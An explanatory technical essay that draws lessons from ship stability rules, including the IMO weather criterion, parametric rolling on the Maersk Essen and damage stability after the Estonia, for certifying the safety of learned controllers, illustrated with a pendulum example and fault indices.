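Area $b$ ends at 50°, at the angle where an opening floods, or at the angle where the righting arm falls back below the gust's lever, whichever comes first. Reed's comparison of *Captain* and *Monarch* used the same balance but left out the roll to windward.

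Suppose that each of the two barges from the earlier sections carries cargo that forms a wall against the wind, 40 metres long and reaching 7 metres above the water. The prescribed wind has a steady heeling lever of 6.8 centimetres and heels either barge by 6.5°. If the waves then roll the barge 20° to windward, it gains 50 tonne-metres of energy as it rolls back. The barge with the higher deck can absorb 161 tonne-metres and passes, while the one with the lower deck can absorb only 36 and capsizes. In the actual rule, the roll angle is calculated from the hull's proportions, its bilge keels (fins along the bottom corners) and its roll period, rather than assumed.

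The prescribed wind speed is 26 metres per second (about 94 km/h). According to IMO, Japanese naval architects chose it by running their stability calculation on 50 ships and picking the wind speed that separated the unsafe ships from the safe ones, rather than taking it directly from wind records. They did this because several parts of the calculation were uncertain, including hull drag, wave steepness and roll damping, so nobody could tell how safe a ship that passed would be. The sample included 13 ocean-going ships. Five counted as unsafe: a torpedo boat and a destroyer that had sunk, and three passenger ships with too little stability. The other eight were cargo and passenger ships that counted as safe.

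The factor of 1.5 for gusts comes from measurements in storms, where the ratio of gust to steady wind force averaged 1.5 and reached 1.7. The designers used the average because the measurements covered about two hours, whereas a ship can capsize in 3 to 8 seconds. When IMO later replaced the Japanese formula for the roll angle with one based on a Soviet standard, it added a tuning factor to keep the overall severity the same.

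A fitted wind speed absorbs the errors in the rest of the calculation, so it makes sense only together with that calculation. A designer who improved the drag formula would have to fit the wind speed again. Engineers who test learned controllers with a standard gust or push must also choose whether to take its strength from measurements or adjust it until the test fails the controllers that have failed in service. The second method needs fewer assumptions about physics, but it requires a record of failures that, as the previous section showed, hardly anyone has.

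### Why a still-water curve fails in waves

The weather criterion still uses the righting-arm curve for calm water. *IMO Second Generation Intact Stability Criteria* (Petacco and Gualeni, 2020) describes how that curve changes in waves about as long as the ship. When a wave crest is amidships, the waterplane and the distribution of underwater volume change, and the righting arm can shrink severely; it grows when a trough is amidships. Metacentric height therefore rises and falls as each wave passes.

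If the ship meets waves at twice its natural roll frequency, this variation can build up a large roll without any sideways push. At the end of a roll the ship is in a trough, and its strong righting moment throws it back towards upright. By the time it gets there, a crest has arrived, the righting moment is weak, and the ship rolls further to the other side than before. For small angles, the motion follows

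$$\ddot\varphi + 2\zeta\omega_0\dot\varphi + \omega_0^2\,(1 + h\cos\omega_e t)\,\varphi = 0,$$

where $\omega_0$ is the natural roll frequency, $\omega_e$ the frequency at which the ship meets the waves, $\zeta$ the damping as a share of the amount that would stop all oscillation, and $h$ the share by which metacentric height varies. When $\omega_e = 2\omega_0$, the roll grows if $h$ exceeds about $4\zeta$. A ship with 5% damping becomes vulnerable when its metacentric height varies by about 20%. If it varies by 50%, each full roll is about 1.6 times as large as the last, and a roll of 2° reaches 30° in about six cycles.

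A controlled machine can fail the same way. If the example pendulum stands on a base that moves up and down, such as a boat's deck, the base's acceleration alternately adds to and subtracts from gravity, so the net restoring slope under policy A varies around its value of 5 N·m/rad. If the base rises and falls by 11 centimetres either way every 1.4 seconds, the slope stays between about 2.8 and 7.2 N·m/rad. The loop would be stable if the slope were held constant anywhere in that range. But the base is moving at twice the pendulum's natural frequency, and at that frequency 11 centimetres is about the amplitude above which any small tilt grows from swing to swing. A certificate that covers every constant value of a load or a payload therefore doesn't necessarily cover a value that varies in step with the machine's own motion.

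### Five failure modes and three levels of assessment

IMO's second generation criteria cover five ways waves can endanger an intact ship. For each, a ship can pass a simple first test, a more detailed second test or a full simulation.

| Failure mode | What happens | The ship passes the first test if |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ship condition | A ship without power lies side-on to wind and waves, and a gust strikes as it rolls | It meets the weather criterion, with a longer table of wave steepness |
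| Parametric rolling | Changes in metacentric height build up a roll | The variation, as a share of metacentric height, is below a limit of 0.17 to 1.87 that depends on the hull |
| Pure loss of stability | A wave from astern travels slightly faster than the ship, so the crest stays amidships for a long time | Metacentric height on the wave is at least 0.05 m |
| Surf-riding and broaching | A wave carries the ship along at the wave's speed, and the ship turns sharply despite the rudder | It is at least 200 m long, or its Froude number is at most 0.30 |
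| Excessive acceleration | A ship with a very large metacentric height rolls fast enough to throw people and cargo about | The estimated sideways acceleration is at most 4.64 m/s² |

The Froude number is the ship's speed divided by $\sqrt{gL}$, where $L$ is its length. The table leaves out a geometric condition on freeboard that applies to parametric rolling and pure loss of stability.

The second level brings in the sea. A table for the North Atlantic lists how often each combination of wave height $H$ and wave period $T$ occurs. The naval architect calculates a failure index $C_s$ for every combination and takes the weighted sum,

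$$C = \sum_{H}\sum_{T} C_s(H,T)\,W(H,T),$$

where $W$ is the share of time that the sea spends in that state. For the dead ship condition and pure loss of stability, $C$ must not exceed 0.06. For surf-riding the limit is 0.005.

At the third level, called direct stability assessment, the designer simulates the ship's motion in irregular waves or tests a model in a tank. A failure is a roll beyond 40° (or beyond the angle of capsize or flooding, if that is smaller) or a sideways acceleration above 9.81 m/s² at the highest place where people may stand. Designers can estimate the failure rate over all conditions or simulate only a few severe ones. The simplest version uses the average of the largest roll in three hours, and its limits are half as large to allow for the method's inaccuracy. A ship that fails the assessment may still sail under operating restrictions, such as a maximum wave height.

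The lower levels of the ship criteria take less work to apply, so they should be stricter, and a ship that passes one level should also pass the next. Petacco and Gualeni report that this does not always hold. The first two levels can disagree about the dead ship condition, partly because the first balances energies and the second simulates the roll. Engineers who verify neural networks also progress from fast, crude bounds to slow, exact ones. In their case the order is guaranteed, because a sound crude bound can reject a safe controller but never accept an unsafe one. The ship criteria have no such guarantee because they approximate different physics at each level.

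### The *Maersk Essen*

On the morning of 16 January 2021, the 366-metre container ship *Maersk Essen* was crossing the Pacific north of Hawaii with a swell of about 6 metres coming from behind on the port side. The crew had met similar or worse seas three days earlier without trouble. At 08:04 the ship suddenly rolled about 15° to each side. Three minutes later it began to roll again, further each time, and containers had fallen overboard by the time it steadied.

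The Maersk Essen rolled as far as 30° and lost hundreds of containers. The Danish accident investigator, DMAIB, first announced a loss of about 250 and then corrected it to 750, according to its *MAERSK ESSEN* (2021). The count in port was 689 lost and 258 damaged, according to DMAIB's *Marine accident report on Maersk Essen's loss of cargo* (2022).

The investigators judged parametric rolling the most likely cause. The ship's natural roll period was 42.8 seconds, and it was meeting waves every 18.5 to 22.2 seconds, close to half that period. In calm water, its righting arm stayed positive up to 55°. On the crest of a wave 6.7 metres high and 399 metres long, however, the upright position was unstable, and the ship would have heeled to 18° before reaching equilibrium. When the containers went overboard, the metacentric height rose from 0.95 to 2.44 metres, which changed the roll period and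 stopped the resonance.

In *Experiences gained on the use of the Interim guidelines* (2023), Denmark and the World Shipping Council, an association of container lines, then checked whether the new criteria would have identified the ship as vulnerable. In the loading condition of the accident, the ship passed the parametric rolling check in a standard second-level program, which simulates only the roll, but failed in a more elaborate simulation with all six directions of motion. The simpler level is meant to be stricter, but here it passed a ship that the accident had already shown to be vulnerable.

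According to Denmark and WSC, the contradiction seems to come from the different methods of calculation. The simulation that the ship failed also used the criteria's standard wave table, so the table alone cannot explain why the ship passed the criteria. Denmark and WSC still question whether that table suits ships that sail worldwide. The Pacific swell that morning had a period of 15 to 18 seconds, and such waves have little weight in a table based mainly on the North Atlantic. *Investigation of ship vulnerability to SGISC based failure modes* (Khalid, 2025) also treats the single table as a key limitation of the criteria. The criteria also test each failure mode separately, but Stefan Krüger, an independent expert from the Technical University of Hamburg, concluded that parametric rolling and loss of stability on the wave crest had acted together.

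It is also unclear what should count as failure. The second-level simulation counts a roll above 25° as a failure, but the ship's own loading program set the limit at 19.18°, beyond which the forces on the container lashings would exceed their safe working load. Denmark and WSC add that a ship like this might never capsize by parametric rolling, because it would lose deck cargo first and become more stable. They asked IMO to clarify whether the criteria are meant to protect the ship or the cargo. A designer who certifies a learned controller has to make the same decision, for example whether a drone that drops its load but stays in the air has failed.

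Similar accidents happened less than a year before and after. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) found that the *ONE Apus* had been sailing in conditions that can cause parametric rolling when it lost 1,841 containers in late 2020. According to TSB's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M21P0297*, parametric rolling heeled the *ZIM Kingston* to 36° while it was drifting off the Canadian coast in October 2021.

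The criteria remain voluntary. According to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 7), 3-7 February 2020* (2020), its ship-design sub-committee agreed them as interim guidelines after two decades of work. It asked designers to try them alongside the mandatory rules. In December 2025, *Summary of Pending IMO Legislation* (2025), from the leisure-boat trade association ICOMIA, still listed their entry into force as "to be confirmed". IMO's account of the next meeting, *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026), reports no decision on them. Ships therefore still sail under mandatory criteria for calm water and a fitted wind.

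### Pushing the pendulum

The calculations for the example pendulum have so far assumed that nothing disturbs it after the first knock. Now let a steady torque of 1 N·m, perhaps from wind, push the rod to one side under policy A. The rod settles at a tilt of 11.3°, where the net restoring torque equals the push. On that side, it can now recover only up to 36.9°, where $7 - 10\sin\theta = 1$, instead of 44.4°. The recoverable energy is the area between the restoring curve and the line at 1 N·m:

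$$\int_{11.3°}^{36.9°} \bigl(R(\theta) - 1\bigr)\,d\theta \approx 0.33 \text{ J}.$$

Without the push, the reserve was 0.94 J. The torque is only 40% of the largest that the policy can hold, but it removes about 65% of the reserve because it raises the lower edge of the area and cuts off both ends.

The timing of a disturbance matters as much as its strength. The table gives the largest torque each policy can withstand if the rod starts upright and at rest, with friction included.

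| Disturbing torque | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly and then stays constant | 2.5 N·m | 2.7 N·m |
| Starts suddenly and then stays constant | 1.6 N·m | 1.8 N·m |
| Varies in the most damaging way | about 0.48 N·m | about 0.33 N·m |

The second row corresponds to the gust in the weather criterion, without the windward roll. In the last row, the torque always pushes in the direction the rod is moving. A torque of size $D$ adds energy at the rate $D|\omega|$, while friction removes it at $0.5\,\omega^2$, so the swings grow as long as the rod's speed stays below $2D$. A torque of 1 N·m therefore adds energy faster than friction removes it at any speed below 2 rad/s. Near upright, policy A can recover only from motion slower than this, so it has no safe starting state against such a torque.

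Policy B withstands steady and sudden pushes better than policy A does, but policy A is better at withstanding well-timed pushes. An engineer therefore cannot rank the two by how much disturbance they tolerate without also stating how the disturbance may vary.

### How forcing erodes the safe starting states

Real waves are neither constant nor perfectly timed, so the periodic case lies between these extremes. In the late 1980s J. M. T. Thompson, an applied mathematician at University College London, and his colleague Mohamed Soliman studied a simple model of a ship rolling in regular waves:

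$$\ddot{x} + \beta\dot{x} + x - x^2 = F\sin\omega t.$$

Here $x$ is the heel, scaled so that the ship loses its righting arm at $x = 1$, $\beta$ is the damping and $F$ is the strength of the waves. Without waves, the starting states that return to upright form a single compact region. Soliman and Thompson measured how waves erode this region with an integrity measure, which is the area of starting states that still avoid capsize at a given $F$ divided by the area without waves. They also measured the shortest distance from the steady rolling motion to the edge of the region.

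For weak waves the area hardly changes. Above a threshold, thin fingers of capsizing states begin to reach into the region from its edge, and the edge becomes fractal. A standard calculation, Melnikov's method, estimates the threshold by comparing the energy that the waves supply near the edge with the energy lost to damping:

$$F_M = \frac{\beta\,\sinh(\pi\omega)}{5\pi\omega^2}.$$

With Thompson's values, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.85$, this gives 0.063. A ship already rolling steadily can keep doing so until $F$ reaches about 0.11. Between these two values, the fingers spread and the safe area collapses over a fairly narrow range of wave strength.

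Slowly increasing the waves until the ship capsizes would therefore give a limit of 0.11, although a ship hit by a short burst of waves, or starting from a slightly different state, could capsize well below that limit. For that reason, Thompson and the engineer R. C. T. Rainey proposed testing ship models with short bursts of waves. The advice also applies to controllers. If engineers place a robot on a shaking platform and raise the amplitude until it falls, they measure the amplitude at which one steady motion disappears. To measure integrity, they would have to start the robot from many different states at each amplitude and count how many recover. This takes many more runs, but it would detect the loss of safe states long before the steady motion disappears.

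### The safe set as a game

Another approach is to ask what the best possible controller could do against the worst possible disturbance. Control engineers treat this as a game in which the controller chooses an action $u$ within the limits of the motors, and an imaginary opponent chooses a disturbance $d$ within a stated bound. Let $\ell(x)$ be positive as long as the machine has not failed, for instance the angle left before the rod is horizontal. The value of the game from a state $x$ is the smallest $\ell$ that ever occurs if both sides play perfectly:

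$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell\bigl(x(t)\bigr).$$

The states where $V$ is positive make up the safe set. The calculation, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds $V$ by solving

$$\min\Bigl\{\ell(x) - V(x),\;\; \max_u \min_d\, \nabla V(x)^\top f(x,u,d)\Bigr\} = 0.$$

In words, either the present moment is the worst that will ever come, or $V$ stays constant while both sides play their best moves.

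The game is easy to solve for the pendulum. Near the limit, a 7 N·m motor does best to push back with full force, and the opponent does best to push outwards with 1 N·m, so their combined torque is 6 N·m towards upright. If the rod is at rest, the controller can keep it from falling at any tilt below 36.9°, where gravity's torque equals 6 N·m. The limits for a knock to the upright rod are as follows.

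| Hardest survivable knock | No disturbance | Any torque up to 1 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible controller with a 7 N·m motor | 2.5 rad/s | 2.1 rad/s |
| Policy A, with the same motor | 1.6 rad/s | none |

Policy A wastes much of its motor's capacity. It applies full torque only beyond 26.7° of tilt, and it does not respond to speed, so it does nothing to brake a rod that is nearly upright but moving fast.

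The safe set, in the first row of the table, depends on the machine, its motors, the definition of failure and the bound on the disturbance, but not on the policy. Retraining can bring a policy closer to using the whole set, but only a stronger motor, a lighter load or calmer conditions can enlarge the set. This makes the safe set a better counterpart to the righting-arm curve than a region of attraction, which changes with every new version of the policy. An engineer can work out the safe set without knowing the network, so a monitor can enforce it on a controller that nobody has analysed.

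The game assumes that the controller knows the state exactly and reacts instantly. With the delays of 20 to 100 milliseconds described earlier, the true safe set is smaller. The game includes an opponent only to calculate the worst case, since real wind does not choose its direction or strength in response to the controller.

### Scale and accuracy

The usual way to solve the equation is to store $V$ on a grid. With 100 values for each state variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points, a cart and pole 100 million, and a drone with 12 variables 10²⁴, which is more than any computer can hold. In practice, grids stop being usable at about five or six variables. DeepReach, published by Bansal and Tomlin in 2021, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation, and they applied it to problems with nine and ten variables. The network only approximates $V$, however, and where it overestimates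 $V$ it can label unsafe states as safe.

Exact answers are hard to get even for a fixed policy, as the earlier attempts at proofs for drones and CartPole showed. In the full game, the program must also search over every action the controller could take.

Sampling provides a check that takes less computation. Suppose an engineer keeps only the states where the network's estimate of $V$ exceeds some cautious level, draws 30,000 of them at random, simulates each against the disturbance and sees no failures. By the rule of three from the previous section, at most about 1 in 10,000 states in that set fails, with 95% confidence. This bound means little unless the simulated disturbance is close to the worst one. The disturbance is usually derived from the same network, so an error in $V$ can both make an unsafe state look safe and make the simulated disturbance too weak to reveal the mistake.

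### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

A worst-case bound needs a limit on the disturbance, and the result can change completely with that limit. Starting upright, Policy A is safe against any torque up to 0.48 N·m, but with a limit of 1 N·m it is unsafe from every starting state. If real gusts of 1 N·m occur independently of the rod's motion, the second result is far too pessimistic. One remedy is to restrict how fast the worst-case torque can change, but the engineer then needs evidence for that restriction as well.

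Probabilistic bounds avoid the imaginary opponent but need a distribution. Suppose that random buffeting keeps the rod under policy A moving with a typical speed $\sigma$ of 0.25 rad/s. For noise with no memory and a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², a classical formula due to the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the approximate rate of falls over one edge as

$$\frac{\omega_0}{2\pi}\,e^{-\Delta E/\sigma^2},$$

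where $\omega_0$ is the natural frequency of the swing and $\Delta E$ the recoverable energy in joules. With 0.94 J, and an edge on either side, the rod falls about once in two months. With the steady torque of 1 N·m added, only 0.33 J is left on one side, and it falls about every nine minutes. The area under the curve thus has a direct probabilistic meaning, but it sits in an exponent, so a minimum value that is ample in light buffeting can be worthless in slightly stronger buffeting. Memoryless noise also has no upper limit, which means that a worst-case analysis of the same pendulum would find no safe state at all.

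The naval rules contain both a worst-case bound and an average one. The weather criterion prescribes a single bad sequence of events, with its severity fitted to past losses, while the second level of the new criteria averages over a table of sea states. An average can hide a rare but dangerous sea. The table gives little weight to swell like that which the *Maersk Essen* met, so even a ship that rolls badly in such swell can have a low failure index. Testing a learned controller on simulated gusts has the same weakness if the simulator's distribution of weather is wrong, and a longer test does not help, because more samples only make the wrong estimate more precise. A worst-case bound would have covered the *Maersk Essen*'s swell if whoever set it had considered waves that long.

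## Damage stability and the survival of component failures

The criteria for wind and waves apply only to an intact hull. Once part of the hull has flooded, the righting-arm curve in the stability booklet no longer applies, and naval architects must calculate a new one for each way the hull might flood. A learned controller faces a similar change when the machine it controls loses a sensor, a motor or another part that worked throughout training.

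### From a fixed rule to an index

The older rule for passenger ships was deterministic. As IMO's *Damage Stability* explains, the ship's length, the number of passengers and a few other factors determined the maximum spacing between neighbouring bulkheads. The spacing had to keep the ship afloat and stable if one compartment, or a stated group of compartments, flooded. Such a rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often an accident opens more compartments than it assumes. The *Titanic* could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five.

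An imaginary ship 100 metres long has five equal compartments, and it survives if any one floods but sinks if two do. If every collision tears a hole 5 metres long, equally likely to be anywhere along the ship's side, the centre of the hole can lie anywhere along 95 metres. Along 75 of those metres the hole stays between two bulkheads, and along the other 20 it crosses one, so the ship survives 79% of collisions. If the holes were 10 metres long, the ship would survive only 56% of collisions, although it passes a one-compartment rule in both cases.

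The modern rule uses this kind of sum. For every compartment or group of neighbouring compartments $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that a collision floods exactly that group, and $s_i$ the probability that the ship then survives. The attained index must be at least as large as the required index:

$$A = \sum_i p_i s_i \ge R.$$

The value of $p_i$ depends on where the watertight divisions are, and $s_i$ depends on the stability that remains. IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2006) sets $R = 1 - 128/(L+152)$ for cargo ships longer than 100 metres, where $L$ is the ship's length in metres. At 200 metres, $R$ is 0.64. For new passenger ships, under IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2017), $R$ depends on the number of people on board. It is 0.72 for fewer than 400 people, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.90 for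 6,000.

The calculation simplifies too much to give an exact probability, so a ship that only just reaches 0.80 would not necessarily sink in one collision out of five. IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability* advise against reading the result that literally and call it "a useful comparative measure" of how well bulkheads and decks divide a ship (SOLAS is the safety convention that the amendments changed).

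The first cargo-ship version was based on limited collision statistics. According to IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Regulations on Subdivision and Damage Stability* (1991), governments had reported 811 casualties, but only 296 reports gave the ship's length and breadth together with the position, length and depth of the hole. For ships up to 200 metres long, hole length increased in proportion to ship length. Only five ships were longer than that, so IMO had to assume a pattern for them. In a sample of 209 collisions, the holes had also grown longer over the years, probably because ships were becoming larger and faster, so IMO advised against pooling all the years. The choice of years matters because doubling the length of the holes cuts the imaginary ship's index from 0.79 to 0.56.

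### How the damaged ship's curve gives a chance of survival

The survival factor comes from two features of the damaged ship's righting-arm curve: the longest righting arm that is left, $GZ_{\max}$, and the range of heel over which the arm stays positive. In the final stage of flooding,

$$s = K\left(\frac{GZ_{\max}}{0.12\ \text{m}} \times \frac{\text{Range}}{16°}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Increasing the maximum righting arm beyond 0.12 m or the range beyond 16° does not increase $s$. The factor $K$ accounts for the angle at which the flooded ship comes to rest. For a passenger ship, $K$ is 1 up to 7° and falls to 0 at 15°. If the ship rests at 5° with a maximum righting arm of 0.06 m and a range of 8°, $K$ is 1 and the arm and range are each half of their limits, so $s$ is 0.71.

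Designers of passenger ships must allow for people crowding to one side, wind and the launching of lifeboats, all of which can reduce $s$. They also calculate $s$ for the stages before the water settles and keep the lowest result. If the final waterline reaches an opening that is not watertight, $s$ is zero.

The formula is less of a probability than its name suggests. In 1991 IMO acknowledged that nobody could accurately determine the probability of capsizing in waves, so it relied on common standards for damaged ships. Cichowicz et al. (2019) describe $K$ as arbitrary and deterministic because it represents how hard it is to evacuate a leaning ship, not the chance that the ship capsizes.

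### Keeping a good average from hiding a fatal case

A ship's stability depends on its load, so designers calculate the index at the deepest permitted draught, at a partial draught and at a light one, and combine the three:

$$A = 0.4A_s + 0.4A_p + 0.2A_l.$$

Suppose a ferry with a required index $R$ of 0.80 scores 0.70 fully loaded, 0.85 partly loaded and 0.95 lightly loaded. Its total of 0.81 is high enough, but the ferry still fails because the 2006 amendments also require each of a passenger ship's three partial indices to reach 0.9$R$, here 0.72, and its fully loaded score is below that. For cargo ships, the minimum for each partial index is only 0.5$R$.

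Each partial index is still an average over all the holes a collision might make. In 1991, IMO saw no need to add a deterministic rule to the index for cargo ships. In the current notes, IMO repeats that view as an ideal but explains that passenger ships need an extra rule to prevent "unacceptably vulnerable spots" somewhere along their length. For a ship that carries 400 people or more, designers must assume a hole 3% of the ship's length and at least 3 metres long, anywhere along the side, and show that $s$ is at least 0.9 in all three loading conditions. The ship must survive with $s = 1$ if all the compartments within the first 8% of its length flood. IMO also requires a passenger ship's essential systems to keep working after any single watertight compartment floods. A larger hole could still sink a ship that meets all these requirements.

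### The *Estonia* and water on the car deck

The ferry *Estonia* sank on its way from Tallinn to Stockholm on 28 September 1994, killing 852 of the 989 people on board. Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau (2025), in *Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA*, re-examined the wreck after a film crew published footage of a hole in its side. They concluded that the rock on the seabed made the hole and that the ship sank because its bow structure failed.

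Waves broke the locks on the bow visor, the hinged nose of the ship, and the visor fell off. The ramp behind it opened, and the sea poured onto a car deck that ran the full length and width of the ship, with only a narrow casing down the middle. The water gathered on the starboard side, and the ship heeled and could no longer recover. As the heel grew, ventilation openings went under and let water into the compartments below the car deck. The watertight doors between those compartments made no significant difference, because the water came in from above and the bulkheads only stopped it from moving along the ship.

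The free-surface formula from the section on metacentric height shows why an open deck is so dangerous. On the 10-metre-wide barge, a layer of water free to run over an area as large as the waterplane would reduce the metacentric height by 3.33 m, almost six times the barge's actual value. The loss lasts only until the water has run to the low side, so the final heel depends on how much water there is, and *Estonia* took on thousands of tonnes.

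A collision index would not have covered this accident, because every case it considers begins with another ship striking the side. The weakness was in the bow, where three locks held the visor. Roosipuu and colleagues cite a calculation that classification societies' rules would have required 20 locks of the same strength. One warning came in January 1993, when the ferry *Diana II*, which had an identical bow, was damaged. Others came when water on open vehicle decks capsized the *European Gateway* in 1982 and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987. Marine Link gives the death tolls as 6 and 193, respectively.

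The damage standard of the time was adequate only for fairly calm seas. The European Union (2003) estimated that it implicitly covered water entering the vehicle deck in waves of about 1.5 metres, while the investigators put the waves that *Estonia* met at about 4 metres. In 1995 an international conference allowed IMO's members to make stricter regional rules, and the next year several northern European countries signed the Stockholm Agreement, which requires a damaged ferry to meet the standard with up to half a metre of water on its vehicle deck. The assumed depth is smaller on routes with lower waves, and it is zero if the deck edge at the damage stays at least 2 metres above the sea.

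IMO later dealt with the same danger through the survival factor. If a collision floods a vehicle deck, the targets rise from 0.12 m and 16° to 0.20 m and 20°. The ship in the example above, with 0.06 m and 8°, then scores 0.59 instead of 0.71. A study for EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, proposed targets of 0.25 m and 25° to allow for ten hours of survival and for uncertainty in the method. With those targets, the ship would score 0.53.

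### The same index for a controller

An engineer can build such an index for a learned controller by listing faults instead of flooded compartments. For each kind of fault, let $p$ be its share of all fault events, and let $s$ be the probability that the machine reaches a safe state, such as a controlled landing, after such a fault. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Fault | $p$ | $s$ | $p \times s$ |
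|---|---|---|---|
| Camera degraded | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Inertial sensor biased | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| One actuator lost | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Two faults together | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | $A$ = 0.83 |

The total does not show that two faults together always destroy the machine, or which repair is needed. A second controller could survive every other fault in the table but crash in a third of camera failures, and its index would be 0.33 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05, also 0.83. An operator in a dusty quarry, where cameras are more likely to fail, should not treat the two controllers as equally safe.

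Extra harmless faults also improve the index, which is a less obvious flaw. In 100 fault events, the first machine is lost 17 times. If it had a worse camera that failed twice as often, there would be 150 fault events with the same 17 losses. The machine would be no safer, but $A$ would rise from 0.83 to 0.89. Ship designers cannot raise their index this way, because the rule assumes a collision and fixes the distribution of holes. An operator therefore needs the fault rate as well as the index. With one fault every 1,000 hours, an index of 0.83 means a loss about every 5,900 hours.

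The ship rules suggest two fixes. A regulator could require $s \ge 0.9$ for each single fault, in which case this controller would fail on both the biased sensor and the lost actuator. It could also require a separate index for the machine when empty, half loaded and fully loaded, and set a minimum for each.

### Where the probabilities would come from

Manufacturers can count failures per hour of use for motors, sensors and connectors. Mud, low sun and vibration change those rates, so a camera's failure rate on a warehouse robot does little to predict the same camera's rate on a drone. A faulty decision by the network is harder to count, because it recurs whenever the same inputs do, and its frequency depends on where the machine operates.

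The probabilities of rare fault combinations are the hardest to estimate. If engineers had 296 good fault reports, as many as IMO had for collisions, and 15 of them involved two faults, the true share of two-fault cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8%. The controller's index would then lie between about 0.80 and 0.85, even if every $s$ were exactly right.

Multiplying single-fault rates can underestimate how often faults occur together, because one event can cause several. Suppose the inertial sensor fails on one flight in 1,000 and an actuator on one in 2,000. If the failures were independent, both would occur on one flight in two million. But if a hard knock breaks both on one flight in 100,000, the true rate is about 20 times higher.

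Dividing failures into coarse cases also affects ships and controllers differently. IMO lets designers choose how finely to divide the ship into damage zones. A coarse division usually lowers the index, because it counts spaces as flooded that would have stayed dry. A coarse list of controller faults can have the opposite effect. For example, "one actuator lost" might mean a motor that goes limp or one that sticks at full power, and an engineer who tests only the limp motor may report a value of $s$ that is far too high.

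### Correlated errors in redundant networks

Designers often protect a system against the failure of a part by adding a backup. This works poorly if both fail for the same reason. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, its main and backup navigation units ran the same software. A numerical overflow shut down both units less than a tenth of a second apart, and the rocket was lost.

Writing the software twice does not make failures independent either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence decision from the same specification. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if the failures had been independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

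Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why this should be expected. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly developed program, or a newly trained network, fails on input $x$. Then for two developed separately,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both networks fail if their failures are independent, and the variance in difficulty adds to it. Suppose that 2% of scenes are hard, and that each network fails on half of the hard scenes and on none of the others, so that it fails on 1% of all scenes. Two independent networks would fail together on one scene in 10,000, but these two fail together on one in 200.

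Tests on trained networks have found this kind of overlap. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

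Using different training methods can reduce the overlap in models' errors. Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) that image classifiers made less correlated errors the more their training methods differed. Combining two models that were each about 76.5% accurate raised accuracy to 83.4%.

These experiments covered question answering and image labeling, so they do not give a correlation for controllers, but the cause they point to is likely to apply. Two policies trained in the same simulator can both rely on its mistakes, such as a simulated motor that responds without delay. A second network would therefore raise $s$ in the invented index by less than its own success rate suggests. Engineers should measure how often both networks fail on the same scenario and include that rate in the index.

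### What could serve as a bulkhead

A bulkhead limits damage because water cannot get past it, whatever caused the leak. IMO requires it to withstand at least the pressure of water reaching up to the bulkhead deck. Designers must also trace everything that passes through it. If a damaged pipe or ventilation duct could carry water into a compartment that the calculation assumes is dry, $s$ is zero unless the calculation includes that flooding. On ships up to 150 metres long, IMO allows minor leakage only through pipes whose combined cross-section between two compartments is no more than 710 square millimetres, about the area of one pipe 3 centimetres across.

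Machines have the same kind of hidden connection. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots lost every control surface and steered with the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived the crash landing. The three systems had separate fluid and pumps, but their lines ran close together in the tail, so one event could damage them all. The manufacturer later added a valve that acts like a bulkhead, shutting off part of one system if its line breaks in the tail so that the rest of that system keeps its fluid.

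A network that maps camera images and sensor readings directly to motor commands has no such barrier, because any input can influence any output. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Guan-Horng Liu and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. They randomly switched off whole sensors during training so that the policy learned to drive with the rest. This can raise $s$ for a missing sensor, but it doesn't limit what the policy does when a sensor supplies plausible but wrong values.

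A hard limit outside the network is more like a bulkhead. Suppose the policy for the example pendulum adds a correction from a camera to policy A's torque, and a separate circuit caps that correction. Whatever the camera network does, its effect on the rest of the loop is then a bounded disturbance. The previous section found that policy A, starting upright, can withstand any torque up to about 0.48 N·m, however badly timed. A cap of 0.4 N·m would therefore contain a camera failure, but a cap of 1 N·m would not. The cap also limits how much the camera can help. Separate power supplies, separate computers, and a simpler controller that can take over also act as barriers.

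### Margins after damage

An intact margin may be a poor guide to survival after a fault. Suppose a fault halves whatever torque the pendulum's motor delivers. Policy A, which needs at least two thirds of the torque it commands, can no longer hold the rod upright, while policy B, which needs only one third, still can. An adaptive controller that detected the fault could double its commands, but the motor's maximum torque would still be halved.

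| Recoverable energy | Working motor | Half torque, policy unchanged | Half torque, commands doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.94 J | none | 0.21 J |
| Policy B | 0.54 J | 0.07 J | 0.13 J |

Policy A has the larger reserve when the motor works, but it has none after the fault. With adaptation, it again has the larger reserve, though less than a quarter of what it had originally.

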